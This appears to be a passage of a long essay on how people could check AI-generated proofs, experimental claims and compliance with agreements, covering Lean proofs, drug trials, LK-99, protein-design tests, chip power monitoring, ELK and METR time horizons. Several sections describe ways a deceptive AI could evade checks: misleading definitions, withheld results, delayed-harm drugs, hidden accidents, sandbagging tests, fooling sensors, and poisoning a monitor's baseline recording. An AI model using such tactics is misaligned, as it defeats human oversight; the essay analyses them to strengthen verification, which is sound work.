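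On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary prose by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft. Ordinary programs checked Alpöge's proof, which AI had helped to write. The people who run a base may therefore find a long formal proof from an AI system easier to check than a long prose proof from a person.

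### A proof that experts understand

Another AI proof from November 2026 shows what people gain when they can also follow the argument. A research system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs.

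This proof has also passed a check in Lean. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. They can therefore teach it, look for weak assumptions and try its ideas on other problems. If someone found a serious fault in Lean, these experts would still have a reason to believe the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, people would have to wait until a repaired version of Lean had checked the proof again.

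### The enormous theorem

Human understanding of a proof can be lost as experts retire, and experts can miss errors for decades. Both problems affected the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of an object, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, as a whole number breaks down into primes. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

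Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one gap remained. Two of them filled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, died in 1992. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon continued the project they had begun with him to rewrite the whole proof in a series of books, partly because the people who understood it were growing old. By 2023 the series had ten volumes and was still unfinished.

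In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a flaw in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key steps. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is nevertheless true.

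The flawed argument dated from 1986 and stood for 40 years in one of the most celebrated proofs in mathematics. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the Axiom team repaired it with Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon developed in 1976. The old experts were still useful after AI had found the error, and a few decades later there might have been nobody like them to help.

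The formal version also has a weak point, because its statement has to define all the groups on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions, in a library that AI wrote. When he examined it in November, he had not met anyone who said they had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

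That is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definitions had left out a sporadic group, the statement would be false and no proof could pass. But if a definition were loose enough to include groups that do not belong on the list, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem and still provable. At one minute a line, a person could read the definitions in about 93 hours. That is little work compared with reading the proof, but the reader must know what the sporadic groups are.

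Proofs may soon become much larger. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, which could run to a trillion lines. De Moura warns that the current way of running separate checkers does not scale even to a billion. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists support large-scale formalisation but fear that a rushed effort would do lasting damage. For a human-operable base, the worst outcome would be a library whose proofs all pass the checkers but whose definitions nobody has read.

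### When the answer key is wrong

Most calculations in science have no formal proof, so people usually check them against a solution they trust. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

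The researchers at first marked several of these answers wrong, but the model was right and the errors were in the human solutions. The experts who wrote those solutions had missed the errors, but people could recognise them once they knew where to look, so here too checking was easier than finding.

The result complicates any plan for the base's experts to test AI by redoing its calculations. Experts who make more mistakes than the AI will mostly raise false alarms. Even when the two agree on a correct final answer, the AI's reasoning may be unsound. Experts could use their time better by asking for intermediate results and testing those, for instance by checking that the units match or that a formula reduces to a known one in a simple case.

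### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose tracking which results people understand. They call a finding verified if it has passed a check the scientific community accepts, such as an independent replication or a formal proof, and understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it. By this standard, the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem is understood, while the Riemann hypothesis was still only verified in the days after its proof was released.

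Heidari and Mohseni suggest four rules for managing the gap:

- **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why the result holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions give credit for it as research.
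- **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect decisions about what science should aim for.

The dependence rule would affect many papers. Thousands that once assumed the Riemann hypothesis now depend on a proof that nobody could explain when it appeared, and each new paper that relies on this proof would have to disclose this. That seems worth the trouble, because readers could otherwise mistake a long chain of unexplained results for ordinary mathematics. The priority rule would also put the Riemann hypothesis near the top of the list.

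The classification fits the two labels less neatly. Before 2026, experts could explain the proof's overall plan and defend most of it, but one of its key steps rested on a false argument. A human-operable base therefore benefits from formal checks even of proofs that experts understand and feel confident about.

### Is a check without understanding enough?

People can usually catch a false theorem by checking its proof without understanding it. A kernel rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is, and the person running it doesn't have to weigh their own judgement against that of a more capable system. Koberda points out that formal verification differs from understanding, since it shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions but not why. Someone who wants to know only whether to rely on a theorem often doesn't need the explanation.

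Proof checking also works well for discouraging false claims. Because it takes little human effort, people can check every proof instead of a random sample. A deceptive AI system would therefore gain little from a false proof and would do better to exploit something the checker does not test. It might define a term in a misleading way, or prove a true theorem that sounds more relevant to a decision than it is. It might also withhold a result, such as a fast way to break a widely used code, and no proof checker would reveal the omission.

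A base that has to carry on without AI needs people who understand how its proofs work. Without them, people could still use a theorem that AI had proved, but they could not adapt the proof to a slightly different problem or tell which of its ideas were worth pursuing. The training that Koberda and others propose for mathematicians would help, provided some of them spend their time on results that AI has already proved.

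Even the simplest of these purposes requires people who can read a formal statement. Reading the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had stated in their own terms more than 160 years earlier. It will be harder if AI systems develop their own concepts and state theorems that rest on thousands of new definitions. The people running a base could accept proofs that nobody has read, but they should be wary of acting on a theorem until people have read its statement and every definition behind it. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means reading those 5,600 lines while mathematicians who worked on the original proof can still answer questions.

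## Which claims about the physical world can people test for themselves?

People have to test a claim about a drug or an alloy by trying the drug or melting the alloy, because the claim doesn't come with a proof that Lean could check. They can do this without understanding the theory behind the claim. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, and Carter notes that scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors prescribe it because of its observed effects on patients.

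To test a claim, people need a definite prediction made beforehand. If an AI system predicts that a drug will cut deaths from pneumonia by a fifth within a month, people can count the deaths. If the prediction is only that the drug restores the balance of the immune system, they must first get the system to name something they can observe. The reasoning can use concepts that nobody understands, as long as it leads to a prediction about something people can measure.

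### Human-run drug trials

In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, then a new antibiotic, in 107 patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide who would get the drug, and doctors learned each patient's group from a sealed envelope. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. The trial was done without a computer and before anyone knew how streptomycin killed bacteria.

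Random allocation makes this comparison fair. Patients differ in age, in how ill they are and in ways nobody has thought to record. A random draw spreads these differences evenly across both groups, apart from chance imbalances, and people can calculate how large those are likely to be. If streptomycin had made no difference, the same 18 patients would have died whichever group they were in. A random draw would put four or fewer of them in the streptomycin group only about 6 times in 1,000.

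Blinding means keeping people from knowing who got the drug. Patients who know may feel better because they expect to, and doctors who know may look harder for signs of recovery. In a fully blinded trial, all the patients take pills that look identical, but some contain no drug. Nobody who treats or assesses the patients can see the list of who got which until the results are in. The streptomycin trial had no dummy treatment, but the specialists who judged the X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug.

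For a trial to be independent of AI, people must control every step that could bias the comparison. They choose the dose, the outcome to measure and the end date in advance. They randomly assign patients to groups themselves, with dice if necessary, and keep the list on paper, because a system that controlled the assignment could put the healthier patients in the drug group. They take the trial's pills at random from the ordinary supply, so that nobody can send a special batch. They observe the outcome directly and do the final count. Death is a suitable outcome because a nurse can record it, whereas a scan that only a machine-learned model can read would make the trial depend on AI.

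AI could still invent the drug, manufacture it and suggest how many patients to recruit. It could also run its own analysis alongside the human one. If the results differed, people could use the paper records to find out why.

### LK-99

In late July 2023, a team at a Seoul start-up announced that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, and every confirmed one works only in extreme cold or under enormous pressure. The team had a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet, and measurements in which the material's resistance fell tenfold at 104.8 °C.

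Dozens of laboratories tried to repeat the result. The first attempts found no superconductivity, but Garisto recounts in *Nature* that they were not conclusive. On 7 August, a team at Peking University reported that its own samples half-floated because they were slightly magnetic, like iron filings. On 8 August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences attributed the fall in resistance to copper sulfide, which the recipe for LK-99 also produces. The team compared a sample containing 5 percent copper sulfide with one containing 70 percent, and only the second showed a sudden fall in resistance, at about 112 °C. On 14 August, a Max Planck Institute team in Stuttgart reported that the pure crystals of LK-99 it had grown were insulators, with a resistance of millions of ohms.

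Within about three weeks, experiments had settled whether LK-99 was a superconductor. Early theoretical calculations were mildly encouraging because they suggested that LK-99 had electronic features that sometimes lead to superconductivity. But the calculations relied on an unverified guess about how its atoms were arranged.

The experimenters needed expertise to test LK-99, though not a theory of the material. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised 104.8 °C as almost exactly the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure. Without that kind of knowledge, a laboratory could have repeated the recipe, seen the same fall in resistance and wrongly concluded that LK-99 was a superconductor.

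LK-99 was also unusually easy to test. The recipe was public, the ingredients were common, and a sample would show the effect at once if it was real. The claim was so spectacular that many laboratories dropped other work to test it. Laboratories could not do this for every claim an AI system makes. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI can now generate hypotheses much faster than laboratories and clinical trials can test them. The people running a human-operable base would have to choose a small share of claims to test.

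### The autonomous laboratory

The second dispute of 2023 was slower and less clear-cut. In November, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Physics calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of lines that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

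Those patterns can be hard to interpret. A predicted compound might have iron and cobalt atoms in fixed, separate places. A disordered version, which chemists may have known for decades, has the two kinds of atom scattered at random over the same places. It produces nearly the same strong lines and lacks only some of the weak ones.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's diffraction data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged that about two thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that other chemists had already reported most of the rest. They posted the first version of their paper within six weeks of A-Lab's.

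The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) did not publish its *Author Correction* until 2026, after rechecking the patterns by hand. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. That left 40 successes from 57 targets, of which they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They also said that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science.

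The correction defends the software's readings but gives up the claim that had made the paper famous. It also counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, which Leeman and colleagues would not. Much of the dispute was therefore about what "new" and "made" meant, and people had to settle that before they could learn anything from the numbers. The critics worked from data that A-Lab had published, so they could show that its software had misread the patterns. If the patterns themselves had been false, someone would have had to make the compounds again to find out.

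In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), the University of Florida physicists Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results by X-ray diffraction. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met that standard. Ten others formed disordered versions, and many separated into a mixture of substances.

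The low score doesn't prove that the other compounds are impossible, since another method might produce some of them. Results also vary widely between families of compounds, so a good record in one family is a poor guide to the next. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier group that made 15 of the 16 compounds it had predicted in a family that chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15 in a less familiar family.

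The Florida team had trouble with records too. Only after a later, more thorough literature search did the physicists learn that three of their target compounds were already known. One database had labelled one of these "theoretical", although it was in a standard catalogue of known crystals, so a laboratory that relied on that database alone could have wrongly announced a discovery.

### Outside tests of AI-designed proteins

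Biology now has larger tests of AI-generated claims. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had AI models design small proteins to stick to chosen target proteins, an early step in developing some drugs. Both companies then paid or partnered with outside laboratories to make the proteins and measure whether they stuck to their targets.

| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
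| Designers | Two Claude models, using open-source design software | GPT-6.2, with specialised models that supplied sequences and filtered candidates |
| Testers | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience | Onava |
| Targets | 15 | 5 |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| AI's part in the test | An automated procedure assigned the final labels | Unclear |

Anthropic's test was much like a blinded trial. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that the company shuffled the designs before ordering them, so neither laboratory knew which model had produced a design or how highly the model had ranked it. The two laboratories used different methods and did not see each other's data. Their results agreed for 89 percent of the 1,235 designs that both measured. The test could also give a clear negative result. None of the 90 designs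 for one bacterial protein bound to it, although known binders did.

Anthropic, not the laboratories, decided the final count by running an automated labelling procedure on the raw measurements. Adaptyv Bio's own classification gave 336 binders, and Anthropic's procedure removed one and added 19. This change is small, so Anthropic's role in the count is not much of a weak point. Anthropic also released the measurements, so others can repeat the count.

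OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, notes that 18 of the 35 hits were for one target and only one was for another. OpenAI did not publish how strongly the proteins bound. Neither company has shown that its proteins would help a patient, and showing this would take a trial like the one for streptomycin.

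An outside laboratory may itself use AI. Onava's *Biology meets artificial and human intelligence for next-generation therapeutics* describes a company that trains its own AI models and uses AI agents to feed experimental results back into them. In SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* (2026), Adaptyv Bio's chief executive calls its laboratory automated, though automation need not involve machine learning. These tests are good evidence that the companies did not invent their results. But a human-operable base would still require people to repeat some of the measurements on equipment they run themselves.

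People could test some claims for themselves even when AI has run the original experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein more cheaply outside living cells. Only two of the 480 trays of experiments it designed had fundamental flaws. One finding was that an inexpensive buffer, a chemical that keeps acidity steady, has a surprisingly large effect on how much protein the reaction makes. A person could test that by mixing the reaction by hand with different amounts of the buffer and measuring the protein.

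### Claims beyond a human test

People cannot test some claims for themselves because the effects are rare, take decades to appear or cover the whole planet. Testing others would require equipment that only AI can build, or would be too dangerous.

Rare effects are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a treatment causes a fatal reaction with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no such reaction in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

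(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below one in a million, people need to see no reactions in about three million patients.

Even three million may not be enough. If the true risk is one in 2 million, well below the limit, the trial still has a 78 percent chance of including at least one reaction and so failing to show that the risk is below the limit. It would have a four in five chance of success only if the true risk were below about one in 13 million.

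A drug's harms are even harder to detect when they are illnesses that people also get without it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people has a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug causes one extra heart attack per 10,000 people. A one-year trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Medicine has reached the lower end of this range. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, withdrew it after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. The makers of two replacements each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them, which is roughly the number the rule of three requires for a risk of 1 in 10,000. A trial a hundred times larger is hard to imagine. Machines are easier to test than people. A valve that opens once a second will complete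 three million cycles in five weeks, but a run without failures shows only that this particular valve is reliable.

Including more patients in a trial does not make delayed effects appear sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. A placebo-controlled trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago, published in 1953, found that it did not work. Doctors in Boston did not connect it with a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it until 1971. Seven of their eight patients had mothers who had taken the drug, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group. Once the harm had appeared, people could easily detect it with simple records and no computer, but that was two decades too late for those patients. Streptomycin's benefit also looked smaller with time, partly because the bacteria became resistant to the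 drug. Within five years, more than half of the patients in each group had died.

People cannot run a controlled trial of a change that affects the whole Earth, because there is no untreated Earth to compare with. If an AI system recommended spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, people could measure in a laboratory how much light the particles reflect. They could also study volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which cooled the planet by about half a degree. But to predict the effects on rainfall in particular regions, they would have to trust a climate model, and AI might have built that model.

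People can test something made with equipment that only AI can build, as long as they can measure it with their own instruments. If only an AI-run factory could produce a room-temperature superconductor, people could still cut off a piece and measure its resistance. They could not directly check a claim about a new particle that only one AI-designed detector can register. They could look for another effect of the particle that their own instruments can measure, but there may not be one.

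Some claims are too dangerous to test directly, even if people have the equipment and the time. For example, nobody should release an altered virus to find out whether it spreads easily among people. Researchers can use animals or a harmless relative of the virus instead, but then they have to assume that the results would also hold for the altered virus in people.

A deceptive AI system would have reason to exploit these gaps. If it knew that people would test its drug in a one-year trial, it could design the drug to help patients for a year and harm them after ten. The trial would correctly show that the drug worked during that year, but it would end before the harm appeared.

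### Are the testable claims the least important?

It is partly true that people would end up checking melting points while AI systems made the claims that matter most, such as that a new organism is safe to release or that a plan for the climate will work. The claims with the highest stakes often involve rare, delayed or global effects, which are hard to test and make mistakes catastrophic and hard to reverse.

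Many of the claims people can test for themselves are important. Tuberculosis killed a very large number of people, and a trial with 107 patients was enough to show that a drug could help. The same methods work for most new treatments for common diseases, and similar ones work for crops, batteries and building materials. A false claim about any of these could do enormous harm if nobody checked it.

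Defenders of a base might also argue that success on testable claims gives people a reason to trust the system on the rest. This works to some extent for honest mistakes, although the Florida results suggest caution when the subject changes. It works much less well against deception. A long record of accurate melting points would give people very little reason to trust a prediction about the year 2080, because the system can tell that nobody will test it.

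A better response is to break an untestable claim or untested action into smaller steps. People could give a new vaccine to 10,000 volunteers before giving it to 300,000. If none of the first 10,000 had a serious reaction, the risk would probably be below 3 in 10,000, so the next stage would be expected to harm at most about 90 people. If none of the 300,000 had a serious reaction either, the upper limit on the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. People would learn about rare harms while relatively few were exposed, and they could wait longer between stages when they suspected a delayed effect.

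This takes time, and some people would die while waiting for a treatment that turned out to be safe. It also works only for actions that people can start on a small scale and then stop. Outside a sealed laboratory, people can't do that with an organism that spreads by itself. If an AI system said that releasing one was safe, people could test some of its reasons, but they would have to trust it on the rest or decide not to release the organism.

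## Could people confirm what an AI system is doing, or that it keeps an agreement?

People may also need to test claims about AI systems. Suppose they make an agreement with an advanced AI system that runs its own data centres and laboratories. The system may use only a fixed amount of computing power, may not work on new pathogens, and must report its accidents honestly. The people have instruments they trust and may enter the system's buildings. How well they can check each term depends on whether a breach would leave something they can measure.

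| Term | What people can observe directly | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on computing power | Electricity, heat, buildings, deliveries of chips | Chips at a site nobody has found |
| No work on new pathogens | Laboratories, equipment, orders for DNA | The purpose of a computation |
| Honest accident reports | Fires, power cuts, harm to outsiders | Accidents that appear only in the system's own records |
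| Keeping to all this in future | Past conduct | Intentions and hidden abilities |

### Counting computing power

The cap is the easiest term to check, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Suppose the agreement allows 10,000 chips, and each draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. The data centre should then draw no more than 10 megawatts. People can measure the power at the supply cable and check the reading against the heat leaving the building. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10 °C, removing 10 megawatts takes a flow of about 240 kilograms per second. A system that tampered with the electricity meter would also have to falsify the readings of a thermometer and a flow gauge, neither of which needs software.

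The number of chips also limits how much computing the system could have done. If each chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 chips can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, whatever they are computing. Inspectors would need to test some of the chips themselves, since a new design might perform more operations with the same electricity.

At a 10-megawatt data centre, an electricity meter accurate to half a percent could be wrong by 50 kilowatts, enough to run about 50 extra chips. A hidden second site would be a much bigger breach. To find one, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using inspections, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres with chips and many other specialised parts. The records would have to be nearly complete, because if they accounted for 99 percent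 of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could fill a second data centre as large as the permitted one. If AI systems also run the chip factories, people would have to do their own count of the chips leaving the factory.

### What the chips are doing

An agreement might let a system answer questions but forbid it to train new models. The current flowing into a chip rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the work, so it might distinguish these activities where total electricity use does not. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that earlier researchers had recognised workloads from such patterns only when nobody was trying to fool them.

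Several studies have since tested how well monitoring detects operators who cheat. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, fitted a classifier to examples of training and other work. According to a summary by Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, it identified training with 97 percent accuracy on families of models it had not seen. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent against one disguise that was not among the examples, but adding a test that looks for each update to the model raised it to at least 98 percent. Kimpson also describes a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which accuracy was 98 percent across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 percent against the hardest disguise. That study used readings the chips report about themselves, which people could not trust if the AI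 system controlled the chips.

Kimpson's own method records the permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson clamped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program cut the recording into five-second windows, calculated 25 features of each, and repeatedly split the permitted windows into groups at random. A window unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high score. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

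Kimpson hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be a problem in a large data centre, because 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be much higher, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the permitted work. Kimpson also tested only one chip, running a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor.

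The method depends on inspectors having a clean recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in a separate recording scored above it. An operator who secretly trains a model during that recording raises the threshold. Adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to stop the monitor from raising any extra alarms for one kind of disguised training. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it was working.

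Honest inspectors could also make the monitor ineffective by mistake. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that taught the program what was normal, but included it in those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with well-disguised training. The warhead detector built by Kütt and Glaser has a similar weakness, since it is useless if the reference object is fake.

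The scoring program is a small machine-learned model, so the check does rely on some AI. But people could build the model from their own recordings on an ordinary computer, without help from the system they are monitoring.

### Work on a forbidden technology

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor stayed in alarm almost all the time during computing unrelated to AI and during training that discarded everything the model learned. The current reveals even less about the subject of the work. A model might design a vaccine and a pathogen with the same kind of computation, and designing the pathogen might take so few chips that their electricity use fell within the meter's margin of error.

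Inspectors could ask the system to declare the inputs and outputs of every computation, then repeat a random selection on their own chips. Kimpson also summarises work with Baker and Graham, which found that power readings limit hidden computing much more tightly if inspectors can re-run the declared work. These checks would expose undeclared computing, but they would not help people recognise a dangerous design that had been described as harmless. If the system is far more capable than they are, they may not know which early steps lead towards a pathogen.

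Making a pathogen also takes a laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which people can inspect. An agreement that banned the system from running any biological laboratory would therefore be easier to check than one that banned research on pathogens. But it would also prevent useful work on vaccines, and it would not stop the system from passing a design to someone else.

### When sensors show what people expect to see

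Meters and cameras help only if their readings reflect the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how an AI system could make readings misleading, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's equipment in ways too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. The system could choose one of these without any intent to deceive, because a search for good-looking videos will turn up both kinds of sequence.

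More cameras would make cheating harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to set up many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

Sensors that people run themselves solve part of the problem. Someone could take the stone out of the vault and test its hardness by hand. The system would then need a fake as hard as diamond, and each further property people measured would rule out more fakes. Simple instruments are also immune to some attacks. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting physics that people do not know. That attack would not affect a glass thermometer, although another might.

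People could also keep one sensor secret and never use its readings to train or correct the system. A plan that fools the known sensors might then fail to fool the secret one. This protection weakens if people adjust the system whenever the secret sensor shows a problem, because they will eventually select for plans that fool that sensor too. A very capable system might also work out that the sensor exists.

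Sensors don't help with facts that don't affect anything people measure. Christiano and colleagues would like to ask the system about such facts. If it can predict exactly what a doctored video will show, it must somehow have computed that the video will be doctored. They consider training a "reporter", a part added to the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

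People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter, which translates the system's knowledge, would get all of these cases right, but so would a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and people cannot mark those answers correctly.

A partial remedy is for one person to operate the vault secretly and try to fool the others. The operator knows what really happened, so the training can include cases that an observer would get wrong. But a reporter that reasoned like an extremely thorough person would also answer these cases correctly, and it would still miss tampering that depended on physics nobody knows. Christiano and colleagues find similar gaps in the other training methods they examine. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their argument does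 not show that real systems would learn the bad reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for a way to tell whether a model predicts a video of the diamond for the usual reasons or for an unusual one, such as tampering. Like Kimpson's monitor, this would require cases that people know to be clean.

The agreement's requirement for honest accident reports has the same difficulty. Suppose people independently discover 20 accidents and find that the system had reported 18 of them. If those 20 are typical, the system reports about 90 percent of its accidents. But they may not be typical, because they are the ones people could discover. A system that reported every accident people might discover and hid all the others would score 100 percent.

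### Measuring what AI systems can do

Some agreements would depend on how capable AI is, for example by requiring a pause once AI can do most AI research. METR measures ability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. They also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

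One reason is that skilled people have to do the same tasks to establish how long each takes. If three people each complete 50 tasks of 27 hours, the work takes 4,050 hours. At $150 an hour, which METR once paid software developers, that costs about $610,000. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the tasks grow to match, a similar set would cost about $6 million a year later and about $60 million a year after that. Each task would then take a person about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, during which the horizon would double four or five more times.

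METR already uses expert estimates or times from quality tests for tasks where it has no reliable human times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a person who wrote one of the tasks recalls that METR let people give up on tasks that were going badly and, in most cases, effectively allowed them no more than eight hours. Nobody in METR's trials completed this contributor's task, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours the contributor's own tester had reported.

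The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning an estimate of 27 hours into 12 or 62. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's own range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. An agreement that took effect at a horizon of 40 hours would therefore lead to repeated disputes about whether a given model had reached that threshold.

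Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The scale's meaning also becomes unclear at very long horizons. METR noted in January 2026 that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might therefore mean either that AI can replace a person working under a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project alone.

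People have to grade work that has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff could judge the designs because they were still better than the models at designing tests. Once AI designs better tests than its graders do, the graders may reject a good design because they do not understand it.

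A model may also hide what it can do. A test can show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. METR reports that AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested, that they behave better during tests, and that capable models might deliberately hold back in tests of ability. A system that faced a pause for scoring too high would have an obvious reason to hold back. Its intentions are even harder to test, because a system that planned to break the agreement next year could behave perfectly until then.

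### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders can check a measurement only if they can see the evidence behind it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

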